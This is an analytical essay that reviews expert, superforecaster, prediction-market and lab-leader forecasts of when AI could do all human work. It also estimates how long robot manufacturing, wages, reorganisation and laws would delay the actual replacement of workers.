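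The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The experts' median date for this, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century. To include it, we can multiply:

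P(by year y) = P(before 2100) × P(by year y, if before 2100)

This gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. It reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance is 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date in the late 2050s.

The calculation is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. It is exact if the experts who are surest that it will happen also expect it soonest. But suppose three experts give chances of 100, 80 and 20 per cent that it happens this century and, if it does, chances of 10, 50 and 90 per cent that it happens by 2050. Their overall chances for 2050 are 10, 40 and 18 per cent, so the median is 18 per cent, whereas multiplying the two medians, 80 and 50 per cent, gives 40 per cent.

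LEAP's panel had disagreed about machines with bodies before its separate wave of questions on robotics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts predicted what share of the panel's experts would regard each of several things as a serious cognitive limitation of AI at the end of 2030. The median prediction was 55 per cent for metacognition, which includes knowing what one doesn't know, and 50 per cent each for generalisation and embodiment. It was 35 per cent for hallucination and 20 per cent for memory.

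The middle half of the predictions for embodiment ranged from 30 to 75 per cent. Optimists pointed to Waymo's driverless taxis, while a roboticist on the panel called the field "severely data restricted", which is also Goldberg's view. The experts answered in August and September 2025, before any model could play unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, so they might be less worried about generalisation now.

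### A faulty scenario question

In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030, and the average expert on LEAP gave the rapid one a 23 per cent chance. This is LEAP's most striking result about the near future, but also its least reliable. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists couldn't choose a future in which progress stalls, and the high starting point may have led them to expect more progress than they otherwise would have.

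A LEAP author replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That is a reasonable defence of the question, but it means a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects hardly any progress.

Bouchard also noticed a separate mistake, which the pseudonymous writer titotal analysed in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 per cent. The institute corrected its wording, but some panellists had probably misread the question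 too, so nobody can recover what the panellists believed. The later question about general intelligence asked for a probability, so it doesn't have this fault.

### The economists' survey

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used similar scenarios but asked people directly how likely each was. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed economists, people at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the machine is as cheap and reliable as a person.

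On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance of being the best match, which is surprisingly high for something so close to full automation within about five years. But they were choosing between three scenarios, so Bouchard's worry about the high starting point also applies here.

If the rapid scenario came true, the economists expected the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. So even with machines that could do most tasks in 2030, they expected most adults to be in the labour force twenty years later. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI and much less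 about how soon it would arrive.

### Computing power

Some researchers forecast AI from trends in computing power instead of asking people for dates. In a simple version, they estimate how much computation developers would need to train a system with the required abilities, then work out when developers could afford it. Suppose developers needed 1,000 times as much as they can afford today, and the amount they could afford grew fourfold each year. They would reach that amount in about five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024. A million times as much would take about ten years.

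An enormous error in the estimated requirement therefore moves the date by only five years. The growth rate matters more. If computation only doubled each year, the two waits would be about 10 and 20 years. Sarma and colleagues report that such models now give central estimates in the 2030s, and recommend that independent researchers test the models' assumptions.

The main weakness of applying this approach to all labour is that it assumes computation is the limiting factor. Goldberg's estimate of the data gap in robotics suggests that progress may instead be limited by a lack of recordings of physical work, which more chips don't automatically provide.

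### Prediction platforms

On prediction platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can submit a probability, and the site combines the answers. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive have shortened from about 50 years away to five years from 2025, even under definitions that include some robotics.

In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks…*, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74 per cent. To count, the robot must learn from video and cost under $20,000, but it could still be bad at most household tasks. Bouchard reported in December 2025 that the site's median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032.

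Few of these questions are about jobs. One exception is Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which covers employment in that kind of work in 2027, 2030 and 2035. A forecaster there pointed out that removing seven million jobs would take a lot of robots, however capable they were.

### Laboratory leaders and sceptics

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. LEAP's 2025 report, as quoted by titotal, summarised their predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. The economists forecast unemployment of about 6 per cent even in the rapid scenario. Company leaders have access to unreleased models, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

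At the other end, Brooks predicted in September 2025 that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Brooks also argues that technologies such as electricity in homes and shipping containers each took over 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world economy. That is a claim about deployment, so it could be true even if machines became able to do every job much sooner.

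| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Subject | Physical work | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | Excluded | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Excluded | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Economists | October 2025–February 2026 | AI that surpasses people at most tasks | Included | 14% by 2030, as the best of three matches |
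| Computing-power models | Review of early 2026 | General intelligence, variously defined | Depends on the definition | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Metaculus forecasters | Reported in December 2025 | A reliable household robot | Household tasks only | Median mid-2032 |
| Laboratory leaders | 2025 | Human-level or superhuman AI | Usually unclear | 2026–2029 |
| Amodei | 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% | Not specified | Possible within five years |
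| Brooks | September 2025 | Profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity | Included | More than ten years |

Only the economists' scenario comes close to covering all work, and even that does not cover "every task" or "every occupation". The earlier dates in these forecasts therefore don't by themselves show that 2116 is wrong.

### Software and mathematics

Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, and most of those about software and mathematics were too cautious. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored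 33 per cent.

That is an embarrassing miss, though a reader of the institute's post noted that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant five correct answers. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests.

Something similar happened with METR's time horizons. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time took people about an hour and a half. The median expert on the panel expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR's figure for Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

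The experts gave an even chance that the 80 per cent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. If that horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months, as the 50 per cent horizon recently has, it would have gone from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months, by October 2026. METR's measurements of long tasks are quite uncertain, but the experts' date of 2030 is very unlikely to be right.

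In autumn 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. The median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Some doubters thought today's methods couldn't produce the "deep creativity required". In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

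AI then produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, in November 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had predicted the timing much more accurately than the Clay Institute's president. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Later reports said he meant Navier–Stokes, not the Riemann hypothesis, but his timing for a solution to one of the seven was off by only a few months.

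The question behind the experts' 20 per cent, however, followed the Clay Institute's rules, as Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution counts only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The one earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years. A proof from November 2026 therefore can't count by 2027, and it may not count by 2030 if the institute is slow again.

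Mayland gave 2 per cent for 2027, mainly because of the waiting period, and 40 per cent for 2030. Other experts may also have given low numbers because of the rules, while thinking a proof itself was more likely. Even if a 20 per cent forecast is taken at face value, events with that chance should happen a fifth of the time, so one event can't show that a forecaster was badly calibrated.

Several misses in the same direction are harder to excuse than one, but these aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2025 would probably have predicted too little progress in programming, long software tasks and mathematics. Errors that share a cause are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than unrelated errors would be.

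Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he found that his own predictions for the end of 2026 had been too slow.

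Forecasters have even underestimated how well AI can forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls suspecting a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. By 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting contest.

### Cars, robots and jobs

Predictions about machines in the physical world have more often been too early. According to Elon University, 48 per cent of the technology experts surveyed in 2014 expected robots and digital agents to have displaced significant numbers of blue-collar and white-collar workers by 2025. One respondent, the technology researcher Stowe Boyd, predicted that by then teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas and robotic vehicles would raise food even on small urban farms (Pew Research Center, 2014).

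By 2025 this had not happened on a large scale. Karger and colleagues report that economists were still arguing about whether AI had reduced employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. The other 52 per cent in the 2014 survey expected technology to create at least as many jobs as it destroyed, but many of them also thought that machines would have taken over much of the work people were then doing.

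Vint Cerf, then a vice president at Google, said in the same survey that self-driving cars seemed "very likely by 2025", according to Elon University's record of the responses. He was right if he meant that some cars would carry passengers without a driver. But the Forecasting Research Institute estimates that driverless cars provided only 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, so the first successful driverless trip was a poor guide to when most drivers could be replaced.

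The delay between a machine working and becoming common also matters for a forecast about 2027. LEAP's experts expect driverless cars to provide 7.3 per cent of American ride-hailing trips that year, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024. The share would have to triple every year for three years. Mayland assumed it would double each year, which gives 2.2 per cent. He thinks other forecasters pay too little attention to regulation and to how long it takes to expand from city to city.

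Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated robots. Holson underestimated them when he proposed his robot Olympics. But he was predicting whether a robot could do a task at all, while the 2014 experts were mostly predicting how widely people would use robots.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar pattern in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of the essay's technical predictions came true, including the progression from text predictors to chatbots and then agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. So company leaders' good record of predicting what models can do is only weak evidence for Amodei's warning about unemployment, which also depends on what employers and governments do.

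### The effect on very late dates

If forecasters have been too slow about software and too fast about the physical world, it may be tempting to suppose that the errors cancel out. They don't, because machines can do all human work only when they can do both the physical and the non-physical parts. Ignoring small differences between the definitions, for any year y,

P(all work by y) ≤ P(non-physical work by y)

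If LEAP's figures are right, there is therefore at most about a 40 per cent chance that machines will be able to do all work by 2050, and at least a 20 per cent chance that they still won't be able to in 2100. If the panel has underestimated the pace of progress in non-physical work, as its record suggests, the limit for 2050 is higher than 40 per cent. But a higher limit doesn't mean full automation will come sooner if robots are what is holding it up.

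Better software may also speed up robotics. A system that met LEAP's definition could design robot hands and write training programs, but building the hands in factories and testing them in real kitchens would still take time. The time this would save is perhaps the most important unknown in the late forecasts, and no past forecast tests it.

The predictions tested here also covered only a few weeks to eleven years, whereas 2116 was 93 years away when the researchers answered. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts of general intelligence against which to check anyone's judgement. If a forecast of 93 years could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the date might fall anywhere from 2054 to 2302. Nobody knows the right factor, but a forecaster who takes both kinds of error seriously should move some probability from the 22nd century to the next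 few decades, while still treating a date after 2100 as possible.

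## From capable machines to replaced workers

Even if machines could do every job, employers would need time to replace their workers. The survey dates of 2047 and 2116 exclude this delay, at least in principle. If machines became able to do every task in 2047, employers would still have 69 years before 2116. A company can copy software in minutes, but every robot has to be manufactured, which is the most obvious reason replacement might take that long.

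### How fast factories could make robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Growth has continued at about that pace. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). That is 5.3 times as many as a year earlier, or a doubling about every five months. Other counts differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports 19,100, while the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone (China Economic Net, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

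This growth is a poor guide to the future. It starts from a tiny number, and most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots couldn't do much useful work. Production of industrial robot arms, which factories have used for decades, is growing more slowly. Manufacturers make about 570,000 a year, and output takes about eight years to double.

Denain and Rivière therefore ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and everybody wanted one. Most parts would be easy to get, with the main exception of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid in their calculation needs six reducers of one type, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four of another, of which it makes about 2 million. Either figure limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry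 gets any of them. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

New factories also take time. China can build one in six to nine months if cost doesn't matter. Most Western countries need two years or more, though they can convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

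Wartime production shows how much urgency can speed up manufacturing. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War reached its industrial peak, and 2.8-fold a year once the government redirected the economy. Synthetic rubber production still took four years to build up from almost nothing. In the most comparable cases, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the same happened to humanoid robots from the end of 2027, manufacturers could be making 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

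Denain and Rivière think the real figure would be lower, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. These figures all depend on demand surging within about a year, which seems unlikely because the best household robots still often fail at tidying and folding.

### Two billion workers

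To estimate how long replacement would take, we need to know how many people do physical work, but the International Labour Organization (ILO) doesn't publish a total. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (Carrillo, Golin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 40.2 per cent of the world's workers in 2023 had elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, or skilled jobs in farming, forestry and fishing. Another 39.7 per cent were in a group that combines builders and machine operators with clerks and sales staff.

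The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counted 916 million agricultural workers that year, or 26.1 per cent of all employment, which implies about 3.5 billion workers in total. The first group therefore had about 1.4 billion people, and some of another 1.4 billion also worked mainly with their hands, so two billion is a reasonable round estimate of the number of manual workers.

Suppose each robot replaces one person and lasts ten years, and manufacturers make 10 million a year. If production never grew, the number of robots in use would level off at 100 million, a twentieth of what is needed. Keeping 2 billion in use takes 200 million new ones a year. Production therefore has to grow 20-fold, which takes 4.32 doublings, and then continue at that level for ten years to build up the full stock. If production doubles every d years, the whole process takes

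4.32 × d + 10 years

| Time for production to double | Years to reach 2 billion robots | Date, starting from 10 million a year at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 | 2045 |
| 2 years | 19 | 2049 |
| 5 years | 32 | 2062 |
| 8 years (as for robot arms) | 45 | 2075 |
| 20 years | 96 | 2127 |

Manufacturers could finish sooner by building more factories than they would need in the long run. If output kept doubling every year beyond 200 million, there would be 2 billion robots after about seven years. But by then the factories could make 1.4 billion a year, and most of them would have to close.

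Starting from 2 million robots a year instead of 10 million requires another 2.3 doublings. That adds a little over two years if output doubles annually, but 19 years if it grows at the pace of robot arm output. If robots are so slow that it takes three to do one worker's job, that adds about 1.6 doublings.

In this example, production alone delays replacement into the 22nd century only if output takes about 14 years or more to double. That would be slow for a product that could do the work of two billion people, but it is possible because the scale-up is so large. Making two hundred million humanoids a year would take about 400 factories the size of the Texas one and 400 times the present output of one type of reducer.

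### Wages, kitchens and laws

Employers will buy robots only where robots cost less than people. Nearly 300 million workers earn less than $3 a day (UN News, 2026), or at most about $1,100 a year. A $10,000 robot that lasts ten years costs $1,000 a year before electricity and repairs. Prices can fall a long way, as they have for four-legged robots. Chinese manufacturers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent, and their cheapest models cost about $1,600.

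Physical work is also most common where wages are lowest. According to Carrillo and colleagues, elementary and farm occupations employ 65.5 per cent of workers in low-income countries, compared with around 12 per cent in high-income ones. A robot might therefore become cheaper than a waiter in Zurich decades before it becomes cheaper than one in Malawi. The researcher survey didn't specify which country's wages machines had to undercut.

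Almost half of the world's workers are self-employed, so no employer can decide to replace them. A farmer who grows maize on her own plot will stop when machine-grown maize becomes so cheap that hers isn't worth planting, or when she finds something better to do. If she has no other income, she may keep growing it even if it earns her very little.

Firms that can afford machines may still have to reorganise before they gain much from them. Tawil gives the example of electricity, which took more than forty years to bring factories its full benefits. In steam-powered factories, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work, often in a new building.

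Companies adopting AI today have to connect it to old software that stores data in incompatible forms and find new ways to check its work. Tawil notes that many trials of AI at drive-through restaurants have failed, and that demand for radiologists has grown even though AI can read scans. Humanoid robots may need less reorganisation than electric motors did, since their makers give them a human shape partly so they can work in kitchens built for people.

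The law can delay replacement even when a machine can do the job and the workplace suits it. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers need licences, and it is often unclear who is liable when an AI makes a serious mistake. Legislators might relax the rules that protect customers from bad work once machines have a good record, but workers have good reason to defend the rules that protect their jobs.

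Voters may want to slow replacement too. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with economists, the American public supported a job guarantee as a response to AI, but only 13.7 per cent of economists did. A guarantee wouldn't stop a restaurant from buying robots, but it would keep people in work after the restaurant no longer needed them. The physicist interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* argues that countries would find it hard to hold back for long while their competitors grew faster. That argument is strongest for factories and weapons. A country could probably keep human waiters indefinitely without falling behind its rivals in anything important.

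Some customers will also keep wanting a person to serve them. This preference could last as long as people do, so machines may never replace all workers.

### Jobs so far

Language models have been widely used since the end of 2022, so some of their effects on employment should be visible by now. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

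Employment fell mainly among young people in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced people in jobs that rely more on what they have learned through practice. One would expect this if language models are good at using written knowledge but less good at using the kind of knowledge a waiter gains from ten years on the job.

Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs. If employers replaced workers only in this way, an occupation would shrink no faster than people left it. For example, if everyone stayed for 40 years and the workforce was evenly spread across those years, the occupation would take 40 years to empty. An occupation like waiting tables would empty much sooner because few people do it for that long.

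It isn't clear how much of the gap AI has caused. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their results descriptive. They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before AI was widely used. The Forecasting Research Institute cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

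Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. The result was the same when they included graduates who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. Their findings and the payroll records can both be right, because a graduate who can't find a job as a programmer but takes one in a shop isn't unemployed.

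After almost four years, AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, but it hasn't emptied any large part of the labour market. This is good evidence that replacement lags behind ability, at least for systems that can do many of a job's tasks but not all of them. An employer who still needs a person for some tasks has less reason to cut staff than one whose machines can do everything.

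### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their reasoning in four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use them, and organisations, laws and customs change to make the most of the products. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, and experience with real users shapes what researchers invent next.

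In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan reports that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is consistent with AI saving a quarter of the time in those hours. The slides are undated and the figures may be well out of date, but they show why counting users can overstate how far people have come to rely on AI.

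Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back AI itself, because models have finished learning from the internet and now have to learn by doing. In mathematics and programming, developers have largely avoided this problem by having models practise on problems that a computer can check. His argument is more convincing for robots, because Goldberg's plan for closing the data gap depends on customers putting robots to work, which they won't do until the robots are useful.

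The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that adopting a technology is itself work. Somebody has to rewrite the old software, plan the new kitchen and train the staff. If machines can do every task, they can do these too, probably faster than people do, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that adopted them. New companies could also start with machines and take customers from older ones that were slow to change. But a machine can't consent on a legislature's behalf, or decide for a family whether to trust a robot with their grandmother's care. The comparison with electricity is therefore a better guide to how long those decisions might take than to how long the technical work would.

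Machines might speed up manufacturing as well. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human labourers, before robots are good enough to replace them. Its guess is that workers would become twice as productive and their organisations three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work. Together, these would increase physical output 12-fold, which the essay rounds to 10. There is little evidence for any of the three numbers, but even a threefold increase would help a great deal with reducers and factories.

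In later stages, robots build more robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. By this estimate, if human labour were no longer needed, industry could produce a second copy of everything it uses in roughly a year. That pace matches the fastest row of the table above, in which reaching 2 billion robots takes 14 years.

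This estimate assumes a fully automated economy, so it doesn't include the time needed to get there. AI Frontiers argues that AI able to do cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery would be fairly easy to build. Robots have trouble with bin bags and shirt buttons, which is a reason to doubt this. Denain and Rivière excluded robots that build robots from their forecasts because the effect would begin only after many capable robots were already at work.

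Most of these delays would overlap, because firms can reorganise and legislators can argue while factories build robots. Suppose machines became able to do every job in 2047, when manufacturers were already making 10 million robots a year. Even if output grew as slowly as it has for robot arms, and reorganisation took as long as it did for electricity, most workers could be replaced by the early 2090s. Replacement would take until 2116 only if the delays came one after another, or if the last people replaced were very poorly paid or protected by law. But if machines became capable only in 2073, the median when Adamczewski pooled the survey's two questions, the same 45 years of production would end in 2118.
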